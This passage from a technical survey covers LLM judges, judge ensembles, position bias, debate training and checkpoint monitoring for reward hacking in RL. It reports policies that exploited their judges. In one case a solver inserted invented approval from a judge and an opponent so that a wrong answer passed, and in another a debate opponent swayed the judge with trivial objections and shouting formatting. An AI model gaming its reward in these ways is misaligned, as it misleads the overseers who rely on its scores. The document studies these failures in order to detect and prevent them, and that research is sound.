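Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this kind of failure to the covariance of the judges' errors. They treat each calibrated score as the sum of the answer's true quality, an offset that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and an error that depends on the answer. Someone then draws $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. The theorem assumes that the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If $v$ is the variance of the normal distribution that bounds the error of the mean score, that score overstates the chosen answer's quality by an expected amount of at most

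$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where $\bar b$ is the average offset. The chosen answer's expected shortfall from the best of the $K$ is at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

With normal errors, $v$ is the variance from the correlation formula. For $\sigma = 1$, 32 answers and no offset, the limit on overstatement is 2.63 with one judge, 2.20 with four judges at $\rho = 0.6$, and 1.32 with four independent judges. With the four correlated judges, the limit rises to 2.63 at 141 answers, so a longer search can cancel the benefit of adding them.

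The theorem covers selection among sampled answers, not reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that learns from earlier scores, provided the judges' errors stay within the same limits regardless of what the search has already tried. They warn that training a policy can break this condition, for example by moving the policy towards answers that all the judges overrate.

Their tests support the arithmetic behind the limit more than its practical value. In 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, the average results never exceeded the limit. In a test with five real judges, a weak 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, and the judges picked among them. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. The best single judge picked a right answer for 9 of these, the mean for 12, and the minimum, the disagreement penalty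 and covariance-based weights for 13 each. These differences are too small to rank the rules. But averaged over all panels, five judges picked a right answer more often than single judges, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and overstated the quality of their choices less.

Afrin and Shihab also show why disagreement between judges is a poor warning sign. With four judges at $\rho = 0.6$, 70% of the variance $\sigma^2$ remains after averaging, and the other 30% appears as disagreement, which is the only part a disagreement penalty can respond to. The scores alone aren't enough to detect shared errors, because an answer that every judge overrates by 0.2 gets the same scores as an answer that is 0.2 better. Finding those errors requires labels, an answer key or some other outside source.

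### Cost and loss of contrast

The extra judging can cost more than it is worth. With a training cost of $s = 1$ per answer and a judging cost of $c = 0.2$ per call, one judge with $J = 0.60$ scores 0.50 on the earlier formula for choosing between judges, $J/(s+c)$. Three independent judges of the same kind have a $J$ of 0.79 under majority voting but cost 0.6, so they also score 0.50. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their $J$ is 0.68 and the score falls to 0.42. If judging costs only 0.05 per call, the three correlated judges score slightly higher than the single judge, 0.59 to 0.57. This comparison omits any protection against later hacking, which may be the main reason to pay for several judges, and the option of spending the same money on one stronger judge.

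An ensemble can also train a worse policy than a single judge does. *EvoLM* (2026), which trains language models with rubrics that improve alongside them, compared one judge with five ways of combining five small judges of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with one judge scored 69.3%, and those trained with ensembles scored 66.2% to 67.7%. The paper suggests that judges with mismatched calibration diluted the differences between answers. The evaluation also used Qwen3-1.7B, the single judge from training, which may have favoured the policy trained with it.

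Mismatched scales are easy to correct. If one judge uses scores from 0.1 to 0.9 and another stays between 0.50 and 0.52, the first almost completely determines their mean. Calibrating both judges beforehand helps, as does normalising each judge's scores within the group before adding them. *JudgePanel* (2026) does this with the several rewards it uses to train a judge. Applying this normalisation to the three judges in the first table lowers the advantage of answer 3 from +0.53 to +0.32, because judge C's scores were the least spread out and now count for more. The risk is that a judge whose scores differ only by noise gains as much influence as the others.

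Averaging several judges' scores narrows the spread of rewards, but this isn't always harmful. If real differences in quality and a judge's errors each contribute a variance of 0.04, quality accounts for half of the total variance. Averaging four such judges with error correlation 0.6 lowers the total from 0.080 to 0.068 but raises the share that reflects quality to 59%. This is an improvement with GRPO, which rescales the rewards. Averaging does lose information when the judges value different things. If one judge scores a brief answer 0.8 and a detailed one 0.2, and another does the reverse, both answers average 0.5 even though each judge had a clear preference.

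Razin and colleagues expected that using several preference models would make flat scores less likely, but they did not test this. It holds only if the rule for combining scores preserves enough of the differences in the scores of a judge that separates the answers. When one judge in four separates them and the others give constant scores, the mean keeps a quarter of that judge's standard deviation. By their theorem, the smaller spread makes the minimum training time about 2.5 times as long as with that judge alone, although GRPO would restore the scale. If the rule takes the lowest score, a single judge that gives every answer the same low score can remove the differences altogether.

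### Choosing members

Since a model's family says little about which mistakes it makes, candidates have to be compared on labelled answers from the current policy. In Kohli's tests, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of judges. For judges that accept or reject, the calculation needs only the number of errors and how many coincide. If two judges each misjudge 40 of 200 answers, independent errors would coincide on about 8. If they coincide on 24, the correlation is

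$$\frac{24/200 - 0.2^2}{0.2\times0.8} = 0.5.$$

For judges that give scores, the team should subtract the true quality from each score to get the error, subtract each judge's average error on each prompt, and correlate the remaining errors across judges. Without the second step, a shared tendency to be generous on certain prompts will look like a shared weakness, even though GRPO cancels it.

Judges' mistakes on wrong answers need a separate count, because a policy can exploit only mistakes that earn it a reward. Suppose each of two judges accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers. If they accept 15 of the same ones, requiring both to accept an answer removes only five of the first judge's false positives. Which 15 they share also matters, because Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that policies first exploited the kind of bad answer with the highest product of how often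 the policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. By that reasoning, the most useful judge to add is one that rejects the bad answers the policy already writes and the other judges accept, even if its overall accuracy is no higher than theirs.

Adding a very inaccurate judge can still make the combined score less accurate. If the new judge's errors have 1.5 times the standard deviation of the existing judge's, averaging the two equally reduces the error variance only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.25. With ideal weights, the limit rises to 0.67, but a few hundred labels may not be enough to estimate those weights reliably. The plain mean of a few judges with similar accuracy is a safer starting point.

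Noise in the labels inflates these correlations, because an incorrect label makes every judge that got the answer right appear wrong at once. Afrin and Shihab show that two sets of labels with unrelated mistakes can correct for this. A team can compute the judges' errors against each set and take the covariance between the two versions, in which the label noise averages out. Labels from two similar language models would not work, since they probably share mistakes.

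The correlations also change during training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their preference models agreed less about the ranking of answers as the policy moved away from its starting point, yet all of them rewarded lists and long summaries. The team should measure the correlations again after a pilot run, including on the answers that the whole ensemble scores highest.

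## Varying the judging: sampled principles, swapped order and an opposing critic

A team can keep one judge and vary the principle, the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt, instead of adding judges. This averages out mistakes that depend on how the question is posed. If the judge makes the same mistake however the question is posed, it needs new information, which an opposing model can supply by arguing against the answer.

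### Drawing a principle for each comparison

Bai and colleagues drew one of their 16 principles at random for each pair the judge labelled, which required no extra calls. They thought the resulting preference model was "notably more robust" than one trained with a single principle, but reported this only as a qualitative impression.

Suppose 12 of the 16 principles lead the judge to give the gentler of two refusals a probability of 0.9, while the other four emphasise condemning the request and lead it to give 0.1. If a team used one of those four for every label, the preference model would learn a score gap of 2.20 in favour of harsh refusals. If the team drew a principle at random for each label, the average label over many similar pairs would be 0.7, which gives a gap of 0.85 in favour of gentle refusals.

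Sampling principles does not correct a mistake that most of them share. Many of Bai and colleagues' 16 principles were similar and described harm in general terms, so they probably gave much less variety than 16 distinct principles would. Sampling also did not stop overtrained policies from becoming harsh. In the supervised stage, using more principles made the revised answers more diverse but did not improve their harmlessness scores.

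When the judge scores answers directly for GRPO, it should apply the same principle to every answer in a group. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives 0.7 under a lenient principle and 0.5 under a strict one. If it scores four answers under each principle, GRPO turns the difference into advantages of +1 and −1, which are pure noise. Applying one principle to all eight prevents this, because the principle's strictness cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean score.

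### Showing each pair in both orders

Judges that compare two answers often favour one position. Suppose a judge rates how much better the first answer is than the second, from −5 to +5. It gives +3 when answer A comes first and −1 when answer B comes first, so it prefers A both times but by different amounts. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, separates the two effects:

$$\text{preference for A} = \frac{3-(-1)}{2} = 2, \qquad \text{bonus for coming first} = \frac{3+(-1)}{2} = 1.$$

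If the judge preferred A by only 0.5 points, the same bonus would produce ratings of +1.5 with A first and +0.5 with B first, so the judge would choose whichever answer came first. Position bias therefore reverses verdicts mostly on close pairs.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bonus a response gets from its position, but it doubles the number of critic calls. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) instead chooses the order at random for each call, which requires no extra calls. The bonus then cancels on average over many pairs, although it still adds noise to each label. This noise slows training but doesn't encourage reward hacking, because the policy can't choose where its response appears and so can't exploit the bias.

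Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often 17 judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. MT-Bench contains chat answers that people have compared, and JudgeBench contains harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on MT-Bench | Verdicts changed on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
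| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so these rates may not apply to judges that reason at length. More recent models also change some verdicts when the order is swapped. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. Those judges could also declare a tie, so their figures are hard to compare with those in the table.

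The direction of the bias varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order. Haiku chose the summary shown second both times on 794 of them and the one shown first both times on only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second position. A fixed correction taken from one judge could therefore make another judge worse.

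Swapping the order of the answers can reveal position bias that repeating the question in the same order misses. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small judges on 100 pairs of answers. Swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, even though repeating the same order changed none. Hosted models can be less repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges' verdicts varied on about 21% and 7.5% of items over repeated runs, even with a fixed prompt and a temperature of 0. Some apparent order effects are therefore ordinary noise, so a team should measure how often verdicts change both with and without a swap.

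A test for order effects should also use pairs that the policy actually writes. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges always declared a tie between two identical plain answers, but the order affected their verdicts once one answer displayed something like a citation.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a judge's preference for something in the answer itself, such as its formatting. *Judging the Judges* measured how much five judges favoured markdown over plain prose with the same content. Four of them scored between 0.40 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 means always choosing markdown, and judging both orders changed the scores by no more than 0.06.

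### Keeping only verdicts that survive

A stricter rule is to ask the judge several times, with different wording, rubrics or answer orders, and keep a verdict only if it stays the same. Suppose each of two prompts gives the right verdict on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the verdicts agree on 68% of pairs and are right on 94% of those. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the verdicts agree on 87% of pairs but are right on only 84% of those. The same model will often make the same errors under both prompts, so agreement between them can be weak evidence that a verdict is right.

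Most of the evidence for this rule comes from swapping the order of the answers. In Shaik and colleagues' main test, on 534 JudgeBench pairs, the swap changed 31% to 50% of verdicts. The judges' original verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs but on 47% to 51% of the rest, no better than guessing. Discarding the unstable verdicts would have removed a lot of noise, but about a third of the remaining labels would still have been wrong.

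The rule can also discard too many verdicts. *WARP* (2026) counted order-dependent verdicts as ties, which left two of its judges with ties on 46% to 61% of comparisons. When *Judging the Judges* did the same, agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, agreement with the correct label fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points because the rule turned correct verdicts into ties.

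A better prompt reduces this loss. When *Judging the Judges* had Claude Sonnet 4 reason step by step and score five criteria before choosing, the model's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. It makes sense to improve the prompt before filtering the judge's verdicts.

When a verdict is unstable, the team can train on a label of 0.5 or drop the pair. A label of 0.5 teaches the preference model that the two answers are equally good, which is false on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct. Dropping the pair is safer when the judge can't tell which answer is better, but it leaves fewer difficult comparisons in the training data. With a rubric and GRPO, the team should drop an unstable criterion for the whole group, because dropping it for only some answers would mean scoring them against different standards.

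A team with some labels can filter by correctness instead of stability. *CDRRM* (2026) keeps a generated rubric only if a model using it reproduces the known preference, then trains a rubric writer on the rubrics it kept. This can remove a rubric that is consistently wrong, which checking for agreement between prompts cannot do.

### Adding an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a critic to argue against each answer and gave its argument to the judge. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

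One copy of the policy, the solver, wrote a solution, and another copy, the opponent, wrote a critique of it. Each could reason privately before writing. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the solver's final answer was right. The researchers sampled eight verdicts from the judge. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour and the opponent's was the remaining share, so six favourable verdicts gave the solver 0.75 and the opponent 0.25.

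Training improved a single model at both roles. For each prompt, the system chose one turn at random, generated any earlier turn once, and sampled several versions of the chosen turn. It could then compare the rewards of several solutions to the same problem, or of several critiques of the same solution.

The baseline used the same policy and judge without an opponent, and it also averaged eight verdicts. The policy still learned to exploit the judge, so repeated sampling was not enough to prevent this.

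An opponent gains when the judge rejects a solution, whether the solution is right or wrong. If 75% of solutions are right, lowering the judge's true-positive rate by one percentage point raises the opponent's average reward by 0.0075, while lowering the false-positive rate by one point raises it by 0.0025. As the solver improves, more of the opponent's potential reward comes from attacking correct solutions. Debate therefore depends on it being easier to convince the judge of real errors than of invented ones.

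### Measuring hacking by the judge's agreement with the truth

Kenton and colleagues had answer keys but used them only to measure results, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly. They defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over training. In the notation used earlier for error rates, this is

$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}},$$

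where $p$ is the share of answers that are right, $q$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $J$ is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose the policy writes 100 solutions, of which 75 are right, and then learns to persuade the judge without becoming more accurate:

| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
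|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 68 of 75 | 8 of 25 | 0.76 | 85% | 0.59 |
| After hacking | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.94 | 79% | 0.34 |

The judge's accuracy falls by only six percentage points because it now accepts nearly all the right answers. The damage is clearer in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), whose square, for rewards of 0 or 1, is the share of reward variance that reflects correctness. That share falls from 35% to 12%.

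MCC can also change with the policy's accuracy, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, an increase in the policy's accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower MCC from 0.62 to 0.60. The effect is small, but it is a reason to look at MCC and accuracy together.

Without an opponent, the judge's reward kept rising while its MCC fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy rose and then declined. With an opponent, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off near it.

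| Source of reward | Peak validation accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with an opponent | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate recovered $(74.74-72.63)/(77.30-72.63) = 45\%$ of the gap to training on answer keys. That figure is imprecise because it depends on a single answer-key run, and it would have been 37% or 57% if that run had peaked one point higher or lower. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

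The plateau matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a team without an answer key can't find the baseline's peak and could easily train past it.

Some of the plateau may come from slower training. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because both roles seemed to have largely stopped improving after about 40% of the run, based on matches between earlier and later versions. A baseline with the same learning rate would be a better test.

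### What the two sides learned

In the baseline, the policy learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. In one late example, the problem asks in how many orders a secretary could type the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 is already done. The policy's solution counts $2^7 = 128$ orders by treating letter 9 as always coming next. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already be done or might arrive later. The solution also includes invented approval from an opponent and a judge, and the real judge accepted the solution.

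The opponent sometimes exposed a flaw in the solver's answer, as the researchers had hoped. In one debate, the solver found a minimum by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive roots. The opponent pointed out that the equation had only one real root at the proposed minimum, and the judge rejected the solution.

But the opponent also learned to sway the judge. It raised trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording and, late in training, rarely admitted that a solution was right. Training produced this behaviour whether the opponent's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper, describes critiques full of bold text, capitals and demands that the judge find against the solver.

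In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew longer, the opponent won on almost every prompt, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. When the opponent always wins, every solution gets no reward, so the solver can't learn which solutions are better. The researchers limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised anything longer, but left the opponent's private reasoning unrestricted. The limits kept training stable, though they may also prevent an opponent from explaining a subtle error.

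Brown-Cohen and Kenton care less about whether the opponent is honest than about how it affects the solver, because they would keep only the solver's first answer after training. The judge still limits what an honest opponent could achieve. The researchers' critic learned to classify solutions well when they trained it with answer keys, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

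Letting the solver rebut the critique helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to under 50 words. Hacking then happened faster, but the judge's MCC was more stable with a rebuttal than with a critique alone, and accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the normal judge. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage.

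Other changes failed. Showing the judge two of the policy's solutions and rewarding the better one led to faster hacking than judging solutions separately. Kenton and colleagues attribute the faster hacking to the judge's preference for qualities other than correctness, though *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that this judge model gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs when their order changed. In preliminary tests, frozen critics did no better than the baseline, so the opponent apparently has to train alongside the policy. Debate therefore needs the most compute of these methods.

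### Tasks without answer keys

Debate is most useful where nobody can check the policy's accuracy during training, such as when judging open-ended research or how easy code will be to maintain. Measuring reward on new prompts would not reliably show that the policy is fooling the judge in these cases. In the mathematics experiments, the judge's reward rose almost as much on validation problems as on training problems, probably because a trick that fools the judge on one problem often works on others.

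Kenton and colleagues tested only competition mathematics, where a single error can settle whether an answer is right, but an opponent can find some fault with almost any essay or research plan. If its critiques lower every score in a group equally, GRPO cancels the effect. If they lower the scores of good answers more than those of bad ones, debate will train the wrong behaviour. The evidence from mathematics is also mixed. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, cited by Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

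For tasks without answer keys, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a stronger judge that plays no part in training as a substitute for the truth. This would be a useful first test, but the policy that Liu and colleagues trained also fooled judges much larger than the one used to train it. People should therefore label a sample of the solver's answers at several points in the run, without seeing the debate. If the judge agrees less with those labels while the reward it gives rises, the opponent is not preventing reward hacking.

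## Watching the signal during training and updating the critic

A judge that passes every test before training can still fail during training, because the policy's answers keep changing. The reward alone does not reveal this failure, because it rises both when the policy improves and when the policy learns to exploit the judge.

### What to log at each checkpoint

A team needs two sets of trusted labels. The first is a fixed set of perhaps 200 answers, labelled before training by people or against an answer key. A frozen judge should give nearly the same verdicts on these answers every time, so a change means that somebody has altered the prompt or a hosted model has changed version. The fixed set can't reveal hacking, so the second set consists of new answers that the team labels at each checkpoint.

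The new labels give the policy's true accuracy, the judge's accuracy, its false-positive rate and the share of right answers it rejects. With 200 labels, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a change of less than 10 points between two checkpoints could be due to chance. Using the same prompts each time reduces this noise.

The remaining readings need no labels: the judge's average reward, the share of uniform groups, answer length and drift from the starting model. Uniform groups that the judge accepts and uniform groups that it rejects need separate counts, since one kind comes from prompts that look too easy and the other from prompts that look too hard. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*,

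$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the starting one. A KL of 8 means that the policy's answers are typically about 3,000 times as likely as they were at the start ($e^8 \approx 2{,}981$). Some software averages KL over tokens instead of adding it up over the whole answer, so figures from different systems are often not comparable.

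Wang's policies began to exploit their judges within about 50 steps, so a check every 20 steps is reasonable early in a run.

### Four patterns in the readings

The readings in this table are invented. They show four states that a run might reach from the same start, using a judge that accepts or rejects each answer in a group of eight.

| Reading (invented) | Start | Healthy learning | Satisfied judge | Hacked judge | Outdated critic |
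|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average reward | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Policy's true accuracy | 50% | 65% | 93% | 42% | 66% |
| Judge's accuracy on new answers | 85% | 87% | 97% | 49% | 67% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 85% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 10% | 9% | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| Uniform groups | 12% | 18% | 74% | 55% | 16% |
| Drift (KL) | 0 | 8 | 11 | 30 | 18 |
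| Words per answer | 220 | 240 | 230 | 410 | 250 |

In the healthy run, reward and true accuracy rise together and the judge's error rates stay put.

Reward and the share of uniform groups look similar whether the judge is satisfied or hacked. The two cases differ in the policy's accuracy on the labelled answers, which is 93% with the satisfied judge and 42% with the hacked one. The false-positive rate is unreliable in the satisfied case because so few of the labelled answers are wrong.

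An outdated critic is the easiest problem to miss. It accepts more wrong answers and rejects more right ones than it used to, perhaps because the policy now writes in ways the critic judges poorly. These mistakes nearly cancel in the average reward, which stays within 6 points of the true accuracy. But $J$ has fallen from 0.70 to 0.30, and the policy has stopped improving.

Longer answers alone don't indicate a problem. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, answers grew longer without any rise in reward, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

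*Better Call Reward* (2026), on training a model for legal reasoning, includes a log from a run that went wrong. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 points. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007, so a limit on drift would have had to be very tight to catch the decline in accuracy.

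### From over-trained assistants to over-optimisation curves

The over-trained Constitutional AI models, with their harsh replies and stock reassurances, are an early example of what these readings can miss. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea and then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." No single answer like this is clearly wrong, so a judge comparing one pair of answers at a time has little basis for penalizing it. A log of the most common eight-word phrases, with the share of answers containing each, would catch the repetition across answers.

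The same experiments also contain something like an outdated critic. Crowdworkers rated snapshots from throughout training, and the model trained on human harmlessness labels scored worse on harmlessness in its later stages. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was growing more evasive. Its preference model still rewarded evasiveness, but the team had changed its mind and given the crowdworkers new instructions that did not.

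The first careful measurements came from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter preference model as the true reward and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then trained a 1.2B policy against each imitation and tracked both scores. The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true score in reinforcement learning followed

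$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the preference model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $u = d/d^*$ is the drift relative to the peak, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{R}{R^*} = u\,(1-\ln u),$$

where $R^*$ is the score at the peak. A policy that stops at half the peak's $d$ keeps 85% of the best possible gain. One that goes to twice the peak's $d$ keeps 61%, and at 2.7 times it is back where it started. Without a penalty on drift, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to steps. On this curve, stopping somewhat early costs little, and training for three times too long costs everything. The formula is a fit to one setup, and Gao and colleagues note that it fails near the origin.

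The researchers also found that the true score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6B policy and a 1.2B policy, so a pilot with a small policy may give a usable estimate of how far a larger one can drift. A penalty on drift acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy drifted but did not improve the true score at any given KL. The researchers warn that this second result may depend on their settings.

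Later work has found the same shape elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods such as DPO, which train no separate preference model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. Rubrics do not prevent overoptimization either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score of a policy trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% on a separate, harder test around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, although the judge's score on the same test had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

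Picking the best of many finished answers takes little compute, but this test may not reveal the decline in true reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the true reward didn't rise and then fall when the judge chose among up to 256 answers, so the researchers had to look for that pattern in reinforcement learning.

### Training the critic alongside the policy

If the policy's mistakes change during training, a critic that learns from the new mistakes might stay useful for longer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No More Stale Feedback* with agents that shop on a simulated website, do household tasks in a text-based world, run simulated science experiments and answer questions by searching.

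Their critic writes advice, and a separate reward model does the scoring. The policy makes an attempt, and the reward model scores it from 0 to 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The policy then tries again once for each critique, and the reward model scores the new attempts. GRPO trains the policy on those scores and trains the critic on how much each critique helped. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

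| Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Critic trained with the policy | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

On the science tasks, advice from a frozen critic was worse than no advice. Qwen2.5-7B also scored lower there with the frozen critic (72.19) than without one (81.24), though it did slightly better with the frozen critic on the other three tasks.

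The comparison overstates the case for staleness, because the frozen critic had never trained on these tasks. A fairer test would train a critic early in the run and then freeze it. Still, there is some evidence of staleness, since the frozen critic did well at first on the shopping tasks and fell behind later. General guidance also fell from 62% of the trained critic's critiques early in training to 9% late, while precise corrections grew from 13% to 42%. Training took 11% to 25% longer than with plain GRPO.

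Li and colleagues also gave the critic more credit for improving attempts that were already good. For raising a score from $s_0$ to $s_1$, it earned

$$\ln\frac{1.1-s_0}{1.1-s_1}.$$

Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.288, while going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.051. GRPO removes most of this difference because all eight critiques concern the same attempt and so share the same $s_0$. The formula changes the spacing of advantages within the group. If three retries score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, it doubles the gap in advantage between the best two, from 0.46 to 0.94. Replacing the formula with the plain improvement in score lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 3.3 points on the shopping tasks and 4.3 on science.

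*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the critic an adversary but uses an outside check to set the rewards, so the critic can't win by persuading a judge, as a debate opponent can. The critic picks one claim in a biography that it predicts is false, or one test that it predicts a program will fail. A validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia or runs the test. If the answer fails the check, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

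Checking only the most doubtful claim saves a lot of work. On eight-sentence biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 65.3% of its facts correct to 88.9%, using about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000. Wu and colleagues then varied the critic and the validator for the smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Critic and validator | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
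|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic, random validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic, real validator | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic, real validator | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The policy trained with the frozen critic had the higher share of correct facts, but partly because it made fewer claims. The policy trained with the trained critic stated more correct facts than before, so a team that logged only the percentage would have picked the wrong run. The policy also learned to satisfy the frozen critic sooner. Its average reward quickly reached about 0.81, compared with about 0.6 by round 16 with the trained critic.

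The coding results are less decisive. The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The final HumanEval scores were 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether each critique worked, because creative writing has no validator. The judge sees the original answer, the critique and the revision. It gives a high score only if the critique identifies a real weakness, the policy follows the advice, and that aspect of the answer improves. This score is the critic's reward in GRPO training. The policy then trains with DPO to prefer its revised answers to its original ones.

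A Qwen3-8B policy improved from 72.33 to 75.96 on WritingBench with a Qwen3-8B critic trained this way, and to 75.41 with advice from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which did not have this training. The policy reached 75.63 when the critic was rewarded only for better revisions, and 75.18 when it was rewarded only for critiques that looked good. The content of the advice mattered. Before the policy was trained, revising an answer raised its score by 2.78 points with a critique written for that answer, 0.97 with no critique, and 0.55 with a critique of a different answer.

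Alternating between training the critic and training the policy for three rounds raised the score from 75.96 to 76.72. Three human annotators compared the alternating version with the single-round version on 50 prompts, and a majority preferred the alternating version on 36 and the single-round version on 5. The extra gain may not come from the updated critic, because in each round the policy also trained on revisions of its latest answers, while the single-round policy trained only on revisions of its original ones. Kim and colleagues did not test generating new answers each round with a critic frozen after the first, which would separate the two effects.

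### What anchors a critic that changes with the policy

Unlike a frozen judge, a critic that is being trained can drift towards approving whatever the policy writes if both models earn reward when scores go up. The risk is greatest when one model is both policy and critic. A single update can then raise the critic's true- and false-positive rates, even if the answers stay the same.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured the result with Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. The prompts contained instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, but the reward came from a language model that went through a checklist for each prompt. The true score came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 similar prompts.

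| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 73.89% |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.83% |
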